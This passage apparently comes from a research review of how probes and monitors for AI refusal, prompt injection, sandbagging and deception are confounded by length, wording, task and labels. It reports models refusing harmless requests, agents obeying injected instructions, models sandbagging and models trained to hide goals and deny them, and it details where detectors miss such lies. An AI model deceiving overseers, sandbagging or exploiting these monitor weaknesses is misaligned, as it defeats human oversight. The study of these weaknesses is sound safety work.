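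Leaving out harmless requests can also hide an improvement. Tülu 3 has public checkpoints from three successive stages of post-training. Between the first and last, refusals of harmful requests in the unusual format went from 99% to 94%, which was not a statistically significant change, while refusals of harmless ones dropped from 79% to 48%. The gap between the two refusal rates therefore widened from 0.20 to 0.46, but a test using only harmful requests would have shown no progress, or a slight decline.

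Length was a possible confound even though the themes matched. The harmful requests averaged 86.0 characters and the harmless ones 73.8, and length alone distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.654. To test for this, the researchers shuffled the harmful and harmless labels within groups of requests of similar length. On three of the four models, the observed gap was 0.13 to 0.43 larger than length could explain. The fourth, Llama, had no gap. Adjusting for length changed no gap by more than 0.024. An earlier version of this check wrongly rejected every result because it subtracted the length-only AUROC from differences in refusal rates, which are on another scale.

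A more serious complication is that the judge, GPT-5 mini, was told to count a response as a refusal if it merely repeated the request or was irrelevant to it. When the response was just the reformatted request, the judge labelled it a refusal in all 1,500 trials. Two other models checked a sample and classed 63% and 49% of the responses the judge had labelled refusals as repetition or irrelevance. Llama's 99% is therefore better understood as how often it didn't help than how often it declined. Excluding responses that repeated the request changed Llama's gap by only 0.002, so repetition doesn't explain why the gap vanished.

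A separate judge, used to determine whether attacks had succeeded, did worse. It labeled 61% to 70% of responses to harmless requests in ordinary text as successful attacks, even though those requests contained no attack. Zhang and colleagues discarded its results.

They also withdrew one of their own probe results because of a problem that applies to many crossed designs. The probe was trained on ordinary requests and tested on the same requests in the unusual format, where it separated harmful from harmless almost perfectly. Because it had seen every request in training, it could recognise them individually. On requests held out of training, its AUROC fell to between 0.618 and 0.811. All versions of an item therefore have to be on the same side of the train/test split. This problem could also affect Devbunova's paired probe, since a random split can put a user prompt in the training data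 and its rewritten version in the test data.

To see how often studies omit transformed harmless requests, the researchers read eleven papers on attacks that transform the input and two benchmarks of excessive refusal. Only one paper, by Handa and colleagues (2025), sent harmless requests through its own transformation and reported how often they were flagged, which was up to 40% of the time. Another attack paper tried a single harmless prompt, and the other nine had none. Both refusal benchmarks used harmless prompts only in ordinary text. The thirteen papers came from a curated collection of 419 and are not a random sample. The count also doesn't measure how often including this control would have overturned a paper's results.

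### Agents that read an attack and agents that obey it

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in emails, files or web pages that an AI agent reads while carrying out a task. A monitor might be built to detect the hidden instructions or to predict whether the agent will follow them, and both targets have confounds.

Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, studied prompt-injection probes on six open models using AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates applications such as banking and email. Researchers usually train these probes to distinguish the moment just after an agent reads an injection from other moments in the same attacked runs. On this task, a classifier given only seven numbers describing the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.97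 to 1.00 for the standard probes.

In a stricter test, the researchers kept the moment fixed and changed what the agent had just read. They then trained new probes, adding two kinds of matched harmless example to the training data: the same moment without an injection, and a harmless notice in the attack's formatting. The table gives the median share of examples flagged at the default threshold, for applications included in the training data.

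| What the agent had just read | Correct verdict | Standard probe | Probe with matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker's request without special formatting | flag | 98% | 96% |
| The usual content with no injection | pass | 80% | 17% |
| A harmless notice in the attack's formatting | pass | 98% | 11% |
| A harmless instruction to a human reader | pass | 90% | 33% |

The standard probe picked up some signal from the injection, with an AUROC of 0.87 when the injected text was the only difference. Retraining with new examples and a better classifier raised this to 0.98. The better classifier accounted for part of the gain, since it reached 0.92 when trained on the original data. But at the default threshold it still flagged 59% of the cases without an injection, so most of the fall in false alarms came from the new examples.

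The problem is much less visible at a strict threshold. When Kale and Vishwanath set the threshold to flag 1% of normal content in the training applications, the standard probe flagged 22% of the harmless notices and the retrained probe flagged 2%. In new applications, however, the retrained probes missed more unformatted attacks, flagging 58% at the default threshold compared with 95% for the standard probes.

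Even a perfect injection detector cannot predict which attacks will work. *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (Sinha, 2026) used AgentDojo's office tasks to separate exposure to an attack from unsafe action by the agent. With Qwen2.5-7B as the agent, 40 runs contained no attack. The agent ignored the attack in 99 other runs and chose a tool that the attacker wanted it to use in 141. No runs showed unsafe action without an attack, so the design can separate unsafe action from exposure only among attacked runs.

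A probe trained to distinguish unsafe runs from all the others had an overall AUROC of 0.736. Among attacked runs alone it had 0.629, and the overall figure implies that it ranked every unsafe run above every run without an attack:

(99 × 0.629 + 40 × 1.000) / 139 = 0.736

Before the agent acted, the probe flagged all 141 unsafe runs, but also all 99 safe runs in which the agent ignored the attack. The overall score therefore depends on how many of the safe runs contained an attack. If nine-tenths of them had contained none, the same probe would have scored 0.96 without being any better at predicting whether the agent would obey.

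Sinha then trained probes on attacked runs only and repeated the experiment with two other models. The table gives AUROCs, and those for unsafe action use only what was available before the agent acted.

| Agent | Standard probe: exposure | Standard probe: unsafe action | Probe trained on attacked runs: unsafe action | Word counts trained on attacked runs: unsafe action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.000 | 0.672 | 0.853 | 0.855 |
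| Mistral-7B | 0.282 | 0.835 | 0.896 | 0.945 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.957 | 0.785 | 0.912 | 0.921 |

The same training procedure produced a different kind of detector for each model. For Mistral, the standard probe tended to score ignored attacks below runs with no attack. Sinha points out that 89% of Mistral's safe runs contained an attack, which could have taught the probe to associate exposure with safety. But the share for OLMo-2 was similar, at 87%, and its standard probe tended to score ignored attacks above runs with no attack, so the share of safe runs containing an attack cannot be the whole explanation.

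Sinha attributes the improvement mainly to the new training comparison, but the classifier also changed. The standard probes compared each activation with the average of each class, while the retrained ones used logistic regression. When Sinha retrained the class-average probe on attacked runs, its AUROC rose from 0.672 to 0.763 for Qwen, about half of the total gain, but only from 0.785 to 0.792 for OLMo-2. Changing the training data clearly helped on Qwen, while most of OLMo-2's improvement came from the change of classifier.

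The word-count results also weaken the case for reading activations. When Sinha kept all runs of the same user task on one side of the train-test split, the retrained probe scored 0.795 against 0.780 for word counts on Qwen, 0.856 against 0.806 on Mistral, and 0.905 for both on OLMo-2. On four attack templates not used in training, Qwen's logistic probe fell to 0.572, while word counts scored 0.794. When asked to predict whether it would comply, Qwen had an AUROC of only 0.615, although it detected attacks almost perfectly.

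All of these monitors would raise many false alarms. At a threshold that caught 90% of Qwen's unsafe actions, the retrained probe also flagged 34% of the attacks that the agent ignored, and the word-count classifier flagged 39%.

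## Deception probes tested on honest text

Deception probes can mistake honest text for lies because the two can share many features, just as prompt-injection probes flagged harmless notices formatted like attacks. For example, someone playing a game may give wrong answers on purpose, an actor may recite a liar's lines, and a translator may put a false excuse into Spanish. Researchers have used such cases to test what deception probes respond to.

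### Apollo Research's probe

Much of this work tests or builds on a probe that Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo Research published in 2025. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, reused its design. The training data are simple factual statements, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth. Each appears once after the instruction "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world" and once after the same instruction with "deceptive" in place of "honest". The model does not write the statement. The researchers insert it as the model's response and record the activations x at each of its tokens. Logistic regression then learns weights w and a constant b to predict which instruction came first:

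P(deceptive) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b)))

The researchers leave out the last five tokens of each statement. The probe therefore gets, for example, "The blue whale is the" but not the words that make the statement true or false, so it cannot learn to classify statements by whether they are true.

This design removes most of the confounds discussed so far. The response is the same in both classes, so a length or word-count baseline computed only on the response would have an AUROC of exactly 0.5. But the instruction still differs, and activations at later tokens can carry information about it. The training data doesn't separate an intention to deceive from the effect of reading the word "deceptive".

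Apollo trained the probe on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and tested it on more realistic scenarios. In one, the model acts as a trading bot and receives an inside tip. If it trades on the tip, its boss asks whether it had inside information, which gives it a chance to lie (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025, *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*). In another, the model deliberately underperforms on a test of its abilities. The probe's AUROC was above 0.96 on both.

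Under the normal model used earlier, a probe with an AUROC of 0.96 catches 56% of lies at a 1% false positive rate, but real probes can catch far fewer. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsification by AI agents, using activations from GLM-4.7-Flash as it replayed the runs of Gemini agents. The probe's AUROC was 0.979, for which the normal model predicts a 71% detection rate at 1% false positives. With the threshold set to flag 1% of neutral turns, the probe caught only 18.9% of the runs containing falsification, and at 2% it caught 56.8%. More than a third of those runs therefore scored between the 98th and 99th percentiles of neutral turns, so a small change in the threshold greatly changes how many the probe catches.

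Apollo's researchers acknowledged that their probes can respond to the topic of deception rather than to deception itself. Natarajan and colleagues found that a probe trained with Apollo's instructions on a smaller model flagged many harmless pieces of fiction.

### Sarcasm, games, recital and translation

Gupta and colleagues tested this weakness using two of Apollo's probes for Llama-3.3-70B. One was trained on the paired instructions described above, and the other on role-playing examples in which the model plays a character with a reason to lie. The new test responses were all labeled "honest", so every flag counted as a false positive.

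| Task | Probe from paired instructions | Probe from role-playing |
|---|---|---|
| Complete a fact sarcastically | 87–100% | 87–100% |
| Play "Wrong Answers Only" | 87–100% | 87–100% |
| Complete a fact counterfactually | 87–100% | 87–100% |
| Recite an actor's line that is a lie | 87–100% | 87–100% |
| Complete a fact as a medieval peasant | 4% | 96% |
| Complete a fact as a visiting alien | under 36% | under 36% |
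| Paraphrase someone else's lie | under 36% | under 36% |
| Translate someone else's lie into Spanish | under 36% | under 36% |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that these probes detect role-playing, false information or text related to deception, but not an intention to deceive. The low rates for paraphrase and translation count against the idea that the probes detect text related to deception. The prompts for those tasks included the whole original scenario, in one case with a warning that deception could lead to disciplinary action, yet the probes mostly did not fire. The evidence fits better with the probes responding when the model states something false in its own voice or a character's. Averaging may also have lowered the scores for paraphrases, because the example response surrounds the lie with sentences explaining the task.

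The "honest" labels are more certain for some tasks than others. Translation and paraphrase are clearly honest, since the model faithfully reports what someone else said. In "Wrong Answers Only", the user asks for a false answer and expects one, so nobody is misled. Sarcasm also misleads nobody if the irony is obvious, and it is very obvious in the published example about the "utterly-unknown" Mona Lisa.

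Honesty is harder to judge for characters with limited knowledge. The medieval peasant claims that the human eye can see evil spirits, which is honest if judged by the peasant's beliefs but presumably not if judged by the model's. In the published alien example, however, the alien correctly says that Russia is the largest country. If many of the alien's statements were true, a low false positive rate is little evidence of how the probes handle mistaken characters.

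Recital is the hardest case to interpret. The model plays a student giving a teacher a fabricated excuse, and the label is "honest" because the scene is a rehearsal. In the role-playing data used to train the second probe, the model also plays a character who lies, but the label is "deceptive". The main differences are that the recital prompt calls the scene a rehearsal and supplies the line. A probe trained on the role-playing data will probably flag the recital too, and that error would come as much from the training labels as from the probe. The paired instructions have a similar weakness because they begin with "Pretend".

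These false positive rates also depend on the threshold. The probes would raise many false alarms as Gupta and colleagues used them, but real lies might still score higher than sarcasm. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a study of deliberate underperformance, also reports false positives from probes and difficulty choosing suitable control text.

### Doubts about the deceptive examples

Smith and colleagues, one of whom had also worked on Apollo's probe, raise the same doubt about the examples labeled deceptive. They define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve something, and argue that many standard test examples may not meet that definition.

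In one prompt from MASK, a benchmark of honesty under pressure, for example, the model plays a Secret Service agent guarding documents beneath the White House, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that all was secure, but it also described its own posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. MASK would label the answer dishonest, but Smith and colleagues suspect that the model was writing fiction. When they asked Gemini who would write such prompts, it often named AI safety researchers, which it rarely did for prompts from real applications.

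A false answer can also come from a conflict between instructions. In an early version of another dataset, the user asked a multiple-choice question about viruses, said they planned to build a bioweapon, and demanded a single letter in reply. Gemma 3 27B gave a wrong letter, then often explained that it had done so deliberately. A model trying to fool the user would be unlikely to explain this. Smith and colleagues think Gemma was more likely refusing in the only format the prompt allowed.

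A prompt may change what a model believes. When Gemini was told that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it kept claiming to be Qwen under ordinary questioning, but it did not maintain the claim in the same way when told to pretend. Smith and colleagues therefore treat the first case as a change of belief, although a researcher who knew the model's real name might have labeled its answers lies.

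If some of the examples labelled deceptive only show a model writing fiction or following instructions, a high AUROC on them does not show that a probe detects strategic deception. A probe that misses them could also be better than its score suggests. Smith and colleagues recommend changing a model's situation and testing how its behaviour changes, which takes far more work than reading a transcript. For example, researchers could test whether the model drops a false claim once the listener is clearly sceptical.

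### Eight changes of style

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (May 2026) changed the style of the text instead of the reason for the falsehood. It tested probes on four sizes of Gemma 3, from 1 to 27 billion parameters. On the original data, where system prompts told the model to answer factual questions either honestly or falsely, every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.998. Performance fell sharply when the style changed. Papernotes' summary of the paper lists the eight styles as pirate, Shakespearean, childlike, academic, slang, robotic, poetic and sarcastic.

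| Training data | Tested on | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral text | Eight new styles | 0.759 | 0.485 |
| Neutral text and four styles | The same four styles | 0.997 | 1.000 |
| Neutral text and four styles | The other four styles | 0.979 | 0.983 |

The last row is the most important because it shows that retraining helped the probe distinguish honest from deceptive runs in four styles absent from its training data. If a change of style had erased this difference from the activations, retraining could not have recovered it. Nor could the probe have memorised a rule for each of the four styles, since it was not trained on them. The activations must therefore have contained a signal that survived the change of style, which the original training had failed to isolate.

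A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the activations contain two independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1 in both classes. In neutral text, the class means are 4 apart on the first feature and 3 apart on the second. Logistic regression will weight the features about 4 to 3, which gives an AUROC of Φ(5/√2), or over 0.999. Now suppose that a new style reverses the first feature, making its gap −2.25, and leaves the second alone. The gap in the probe's score becomes

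(4 × −2.25 + 3 × 3) / 5 = 0

and the AUROC falls to 0.5. The second feature by itself would still give Φ(3/√2) = 0.983. A probe trained only on neutral text has no reason to prefer it, but varied styles penalise any reliance on the first.

The evidence for recovery is stronger for the 27B model than for the 4B model. The 0.759 (4B) and 0.485 (27B) are averages over eight styles, but the recovered figures cover only four, which could have been the easier half. That could explain all of the 4B model's apparent recovery, because the neutral-trained probe would average 0.759 if it had already scored 0.979 on those four styles and 0.539 on the others. For the 27B model, the same calculation gives a negative AUROC on the other four styles, which is impossible, so at least some of its recovery must be real.

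The original probes detected the instruction to lie, whether or not the model then lied. All the labels came from instructions, and according to Papernotes, 29% to 41% of the answers labelled deceptive were correct because the model failed or refused to lie. If the probes had been unable to tell these answers from honest ones, their AUROC could not have exceeded about 0.80 to 0.86, but they scored at least 0.998. Training on varied styles would make a probe more robust whether it detected lying or only the instruction to lie.

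The study also tested whether the probes were measuring uncertainty. Lying might make a model less certain of its next word, so a probe could score well by tracking entropy, the spread of the model's predictions. The correlation between probe score and entropy was at most 0.454, and regressing entropy out changed the AUROC by at most 0.004. This is good evidence that entropy was not the main signal, especially since regressing it out can lower the AUROC even of a probe that doesn't use it. But near its maximum, AUROC changes little even when the separation between the classes changes substantially. Under the normal model, a fall from 0.999 to 0.995 means the gap between the classes has shrunk from 4.4 standard deviations to 3.6, so entropy could still have contributed to the probe scores.

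The original probes were linear, so each used a single direction, and each had an AUROC of 0.998 or more. This calls into question the researchers' further claim that deception does not lie along a single direction. They compressed the activations to the one dimension with the most variation and obtained AUROCs of only 0.61 to 0.80, whereas five dimensions gave more than 0.90. These results show that the dimension with the most variation is not the direction that best separates the classes.

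### The choice of instructions

If the probes depend so heavily on instructions, changing the instructions used in training should change what they detect. Natarajan and colleagues tested this by training 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B, varying the instruction pair, factual statements, layer and tokens used. They calculated how much of the variation in AUROC each factor explained, and repeated the analysis on Llama-3.3-70B.

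| Choice | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Factual statements | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens averaged | 0.6% | 0.3% |

These shares depend on the options tested. The researchers wrote dozens of instruction pairs but tried only three layers on Gemma, and a wider range of layers would probably have raised the share for layers. Still, the gap is large and appears in both models.

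Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect an intention to deceive, because changing the topic of the facts had little effect. Their results fit equally well with a probe that responds to the wording or tone of an instruction. Of the 57 pairs they wrote, 34 varied only how the prompt expressed honesty, for example as an identity, a role or a command. The 70.6% could therefore include effects of phrasing as well as differences between kinds of deception.

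The practical proposal is to train a separate probe for each kind of deception an organisation fears. Natarajan and colleagues wrote 16 pairs targeting kinds of deception such as white lies, concealment and forged evidence, and tested them on ten datasets.

| Instructions used in training | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Apollo's original pair | 0.689 |
| Best single pair, chosen on held-out examples | 0.721 |
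| Best targeted pair for each dataset | 0.797 |

The largest gain was on a part of MASK where the model has a reason to lie about well-known facts. Apollo's pair had an AUROC of 0.374 there, so it usually rated honest answers as more deceptive than lies. A pair about giving convenient answers under pressure had an AUROC of 0.697. In one example, the prompt instructed the model to protect Boeing's reputation, but the model truthfully answered a question about software faults in the 737 MAX. The probe with Apollo's instructions flagged the answer, while one trained on outright lies did not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the first probe had learned to flag responses that didn't fit the model's role, including truthful answers when the role called for a lie.

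The 0.797 overstates performance in use because the researchers picked the best pair for each dataset after seeing the results on that dataset. Two further tests show that some of the gain is real. The best pair on half of a dataset was also the best of the 16 on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. The researchers also generated a synthetic dataset for each kind of deception, and the matching probe beat Apollo's pair on 12 of the 16. But it ranked among the top three on only eight, so the targeting was imprecise.

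Targeted probes therefore make sense for an organisation that knows which kind of deception to expect. Running all 16 at once is less attractive because false positives add up. If each probe had a 1% false positive rate and erred independently, together they would flag 15% of honest responses. But many of the probes gave similar scores, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.97 within one group of six, which would mean fewer false alarms but also less benefit from running several.

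### When the text gives the lie away

A deception probe can also succeed by picking up explicit evidence of deception in the text. The system prompt may contain an instruction to lie, or the model may write out its plan in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Responding to these words is not necessarily a mistake, since a monitor should flag a model that writes down a plan to mislead its user.

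Smith and colleagues nevertheless call verbalised deception a confounder, because researchers often use the chain of thought to decide which responses are lies. Suppose a model tells 100 lies and writes down its intention to deceive in 70 of them. Researchers who label by the chain of thought would mark the other 30 "honest", along with 100 responses that are in fact honest. A detector that responds only to written intentions has an AUROC of 1.0 on these labels. A perfect lie detector that gives all 100 lies the same high score gets (100 + 30 × 0.5)/130 = 0.88. The benchmark therefore ranks the worse detector first and doesn't reveal that it misses lies with no written intention.

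Whether textual evidence is a confound depends on where it comes from and what the probe is for. An order to lie that researchers added to create examples will usually be missing in deployment, so a probe that relies on it has learned an artifact of the dataset. A model's written plan to deceive may well appear in deployment, and it is legitimate evidence for as long as models keep writing such plans. But another language model could read the plan too, and then the probe's only advantage is that it costs less to run. To show that a probe can detect deception that isn't evident from the text, researchers have to test it on text without such evidence. This requires deleting the incriminating words and running the model again. Leaving those tokens out of the probe's average is not enough, because later activations carry information from earlier tokens.

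In *Telling FIBS* (October 2026), Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues trained deception probes on 163,016 transcripts, balanced by label and controlled for length and number of messages. The probes are meant to detect statements that the model believes to be false, which avoids having to establish intent. In many transcripts, the user asks a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and the model replies yes or no. Either reply can be honest or deceptive, depending on the earlier answer, so the reply alone does not reveal the label.

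The test used versions of Qwen3.6-27B trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. Two of these models denied having a particular goal, one falsely and the other truthfully. The researchers removed the chain of thought, which gave the transcripts the same structure and eliminated the best-known cue in the text. A probe still separated the two sets of denials with an AUROC of 0.995, catching 94% of the lies at a 3% false positive rate.

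Because the lies and the honest denials came from different models, a difference between the models might have helped the probe tell them apart. To rule that out, the researchers also compared true and false denials within each of eight models. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two, and 0.63 for the last. Each model's denials concerned different goals, so the subject could vary with the label, but neither the model nor the subject alone easily explains the results of both comparisons. The researchers kept only lies that a monitor had spotted in the chain of thought, so the result may not extend to lies the model never wrote about.

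The lies could be detected about as well from the models' output probabilities as from their activations, though not from the denials themselves. The researchers asked each model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as its next word. This method had a median AUROC of 0.913 over the eight models, against 0.908 for the probe trained on activations.

The model with the AUROC of 0.63 was supposed to secretly underperform at mathematics. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that it did not believe it had this goal, and report that the AUROC rose to 0.93 when the context included an example of the behaviour. This fits their explanation, but the example also added evidence of the goal to the text, so the probe may have been responding to the example itself.

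Another of the eight models steered business customers towards a fictional company called Bird Labs and denied doing so, but behaved normally when the system prompt said that the user was on the free tier. The probe had an AUROC of 0.997 for denials to business customers and 0.75 for denials to free users. It flagged only 2% of the denials to free users at a 2% false positive rate. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model's free-tier persona may sincerely believe it has no hidden goal. If so, the probe was right not to flag those denials, although the same model would still pursue the goal with business customers.

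## Lie detectors tested on new datasets and new models

Several lie detectors that scored above 0.9 on their own test data have done much worse elsewhere. The meaning of such a drop depends on what changed between the tests. In a failed replication, researchers follow the original design and get a different result, so the original number is in doubt. In a failed transfer, a detector, or the method for building it, does poorly on data or a model it was not developed on. The original number may be correct but describe a narrower ability than it seemed to. Demonstrating a confound requires a control in which researchers remove one cue and the result disappears, which shows that the detector had been using that cue.

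A lie detector that relies on a shortcut will often fail on new data, but one that does respond to lying can fail too, if the new lies are of a different kind, the threshold no longer fits or the labels are wrong. A failed transfer is therefore not enough to demonstrate a confound.

### Negated statements

Azaria and Mitchell published SAPLMA in 2023, a probe meant to detect from a model's activations whether a statement is true. When Levinstein and Herrmann tested it on negated statements, its accuracy fell to chance. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk et al., 2025) cites this result as evidence that SAPLMA had learned something other than truth, such as "true and contains no negation".

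That rule gives the same answers as truth on affirmative statements, so a probe trained only on those could learn either one. The rule calls every negated statement false, which is right half the time if half of them are true. A probe that ignored the word "not" would have been wrong about every negated statement.

The failure on negated statements is a failed transfer, because those statements were new data. It comes close to a demonstrated confound, since negation was the main change. But if the original statements contained no negations, negation could not have inflated the original score.

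### Detectors that recognised the model, the task or the question

The sandbagging study by Lin and colleagues, described earlier, clearly demonstrated a confound. Their probes, which used embeddings (numerical summaries of a text), caught 89% of the deceptive texts (95% interval 82% to 94%), but only 2% (0% to 8%) once the honest and deceptive texts came from the same model.

The 2% alone does not show that the probes ranked the texts at random. A probe that had learned to call one model's text deceptive would score nearly all of another model's text below its threshold for deception, even if it scored that model's lies slightly above its honest answers. The probes' high accuracy at separating one model's honest text from another's is more informative, because a deception detector should perform at chance on that task.

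Lin and colleagues found a related problem in trusted monitoring, in which a model that researchers trust rates how suspicious another model's output looks. The ratings depended heavily on whether the answer was wrong (r = −0.66, presumably meaning that correct answers looked less suspicious). But a model can answer wrongly because it is sandbagging or because it doesn't know the answer. If a sandbagging model gets 90% of questions wrong and an honest one gets 30% wrong, flagging every wrong answer gives an AUROC of 0.80. The AUROC falls to 0.5 if the test includes only wrong answers.

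*Same Question, Different Lies* describes an alternative called cross-context consistency, which caught 67% of sandbagging at a 5% false positive rate. The researcher asks the same question in several wordings, computes an embedding of each answer and averages the distances between them. The rationale is that a model lacking an ability fails in the same way each time, while a model feigning incompetence varies how it fails. The method needs no training data from which it could learn which model tends to lie. It could still raise false alarms for an honest model that makes a new guess each time. If only 1% of the tested answers were sandbagged, about 12% of its flags would be correct.

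Dubanowska and colleagues demonstrated a confound in hallucination detectors. They re-tested ReDeEP, which compares how much a model attends to the documents it was given with how much it draws on stored knowledge. The test set, RAGTruth, contains three tasks, and Llama-2-7B hallucinated far more often when turning structured data into text than on the other two.

| Task | Share hallucinated | ReDeEP AUROC |
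|---|---|---|
| Data to text | 86% | 0.395 |
| Question answering | 52% | 0.636 |
| Summarisation | 46% | 0.577 |
| All three together | | 0.732 |

A rule that labeled every data-to-text response hallucinated and every other response non-hallucinated had an AUROC of 0.712. Most of ReDeEP's overall score therefore came from comparing responses across tasks. A simple probe had an AUROC of 0.795 overall and kept more of its signal than ReDeEP within each task, where its AUROC was between 0.64 and 0.69.

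When Dubanowska and colleagues moved five detectors from RAGTruth to another dataset, SQuAD, the AUROCs were between 0.48 and 0.55, close to chance. The simple probe also failed on SQuAD, so a signal that remains after controlling for task type can still be specific to one dataset.

Differences between questions can confound a lie-detection test even when every reply is identical. EleutherAI, a research organisation that took part in a lie-detection contest in July 2026, selected 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong. It then paired every question with the same reply, which said that the model did not know the answer. This was a lie for the questions the model always answered correctly and honest for the others. Three judge models that read only the conversations had AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76.

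The judges were apparently using their own knowledge to guess what Gemma knew. Whether one judge knew the correct answer to a question predicted the label with an AUROC of about 0.82. Among questions that were alike in this respect, the judges' performance was statistically indistinguishable from chance. A judge's own knowledge is a useful cue when the two models know similar things, but it would mislead the judge about a model with unusual gaps or expertise.

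### A threshold that did not replicate

Only one case in this section is strictly a failed replication. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) rebuilt Apollo Research's deception probe in *Did you lie?*. Apollo had reported catching 96% of role-playing lies at a 1% false positive rate, but Cooney and colleagues could match this only by copying an apparent error in the released code.

Apollo described averaging the token scores in each harmless response and setting the threshold at the 99th percentile of those averages. The code instead pooled the token scores from all the responses and took their 99th percentile. With the threshold set as described, the probe caught 73.2%.

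The direction of this change is surprising because average scores usually vary less than single-token scores, so the corrected threshold should have been lower and caught more lies. Short harmless responses could explain a higher threshold if they tended to score high, because a short response adds few tokens to the pool but counts as much as a long one when each response is averaged. This explanation is untested, but if it is correct, the discrepancy is another effect of text length.

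An error in the threshold cannot change an AUROC, so Apollo's published AUROCs remain valid. The experimenter who ran the four-token pooling test described earlier recalculated all nine from Apollo's released scores and got exactly the same values.

### From one kind of lie to another

The same experimenter then tested whether probes for five smaller models, with between 1 and 9 billion parameters, would transfer between three of Apollo's datasets: role-playing, insider trading and sandbagging. For each model, the experimenter trained one probe per dataset and tested it on the other two, which gave 30 transfer tests.

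On held-out examples from the training dataset, the probes' mean AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91. On datasets they were not trained on, it was 0.468. The probes trained on role-playing did worst on sandbagging, with AUROCs from 0.157 to 0.273 in five tests. The other 25 tests averaged about 0.52, which is close to chance, so those five explain only part of the failure.

This is a failed transfer, not a failed replication of Apollo's result. Llama-3.3-70B wrote all the responses, and the small models only read them. Since the small models did not lie themselves, their activations may lack whatever signal a lying model would have.

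A confound may also contribute to the high scores within datasets. On sandbagging, every model's probe reached at least 0.99, including the smallest model's. For 912 of these examples, the question's source benchmark predicts the label with an AUROC of 0.946, because nearly all the deceptive answers are to questions about hazardous knowledge and nearly all the honest ones are to general-knowledge questions. The experimenter did not test whether the probes use this difference.

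### What a score far below 0.5 implies

The role-playing probes' AUROCs on sandbagging had standard errors of at most 0.016, so sampling noise cannot explain why they were so far below 0.5. A probe that responds to nothing that differs between the classes would score near 0.5, so one that scores 0.2 is responding to a difference that runs in the opposite direction from its training data.

Such a probe is worse than chance as a monitor. Under the normal model used earlier, its average score for lies is 1.2 standard deviations below its average for honest text, and a threshold with 1% false positives catches about 0.02% of lies. Multiplying the scores by −1 would raise the AUROC to 0.8, but a user would need labelled examples from the new data to know to do this, and the change would ruin the probe's performance on its original data.

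A probe's scores can reverse on a new dataset for several reasons. If lies are longer than honest answers in the training data but shorter in the new data, a probe that uses length will score the honest answers as more deceptive. The model might also represent two kinds of lie in opposite ways, or the two datasets might use different definitions of lying.

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) found an even stronger reversal in *Beyond Liars' Bench*. They trained probes on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B and tested them on parts of Liars' Bench, a collection of different kinds of lies. In one part, the user asks whether the model knows how to do something hazardous, and the model lies if it denies knowledge it has. Five probe designs, each tested at two depths in the model, had AUROCs between 0.12 and 0.19 on this part. The design that separates truth from negation did no better than the rest.

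Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model's representation of a plain fabrication is inverted when the model falsely denies having dangerous knowledge. A simpler explanation is that the lies in this dataset resemble refusals, while many of the honest answers presumably admit the knowledge. A probe that gives cautious text a low score would then score the lies below the honest answers, however the model represents lying. Probes trained and tested within the dataset reached 0.94 and 0.95, but they could have learned to separate denials from admissions.

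The reversal also depends on the model and the training data. On Gemma-2-27B, the same five designs scored between 0.35 and 0.54. On Mistral, training on lies of omission worked better for this dataset than training on fabrications or exaggerations. The detectors failed to transfer, and the cause is still unknown because no one has yet held the refusal-like wording fixed.

After the contest, EleutherAI researchers tested five linear probes on a broad set of deception datasets. Each probe did very well on some datasets but had a statistically significant reversal on at least one.

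Wrong labels can lower scores without reversing them. Cooney and colleagues examined another part of Liars' Bench, where models answer multiple-choice questions under pressure to avoid helping with harm. An automated check disputed 34% of the labels on lies and 13% of those on honest answers. If every disputed label were wrong, a perfect lie detector would have an AUROC of only 0.765.

### Apollo's method on Qwen 3.5-4B

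*Two Kinds of Deception, Two Kinds of Signal* applied Apollo's method to a much smaller model, Qwen 3.5-4B. An early version of the probe separated deceptive from honest role-play with an AUROC of 0.976, but its AUROC was only 0.642 when ordinary chat replaced the honest role-play. The researcher took this to mean that the probe detected role-playing style.

The early probe easily told honest role-play from deceptive role-play but struggled to separate role-play from ordinary chat. A detector of role-playing style would show the opposite pattern, which suggests that the probe was not detecting that style, so its main fault was giving ordinary chat high scores.

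When the probe read different layers, it behaved more like a style detector. Its AUROC was 0.779 against honest role-play and 0.992 against ordinary chat. On insider trading, it scored 0.458 for deceptive against honest responses but 0.993 for insider-trading text against chat, so it had mostly learned to recognise the scenario. The 0.458 corresponds to a gap of only about 0.15 standard deviations, so the researcher overstates it by calling it an inversion.

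Apollo's probe had an AUROC of 0.999 on a version of the insider-trading scenario, but the model, layers and responses were all different, so this result shows that the method failed to transfer to a new model. The researcher suggests that concealing a tip and stating a falsehood are separate kinds of deception with separate signals. To test this, they trained a new probe on the insider-trading responses, and it scored between 0.79 and 0.83 at each of the first 20 layers. A model has done little processing at its first layer, so a probe that scores about 0.8 there is probably using the wording or length of the text, which may also explain the similar scores at later layers.

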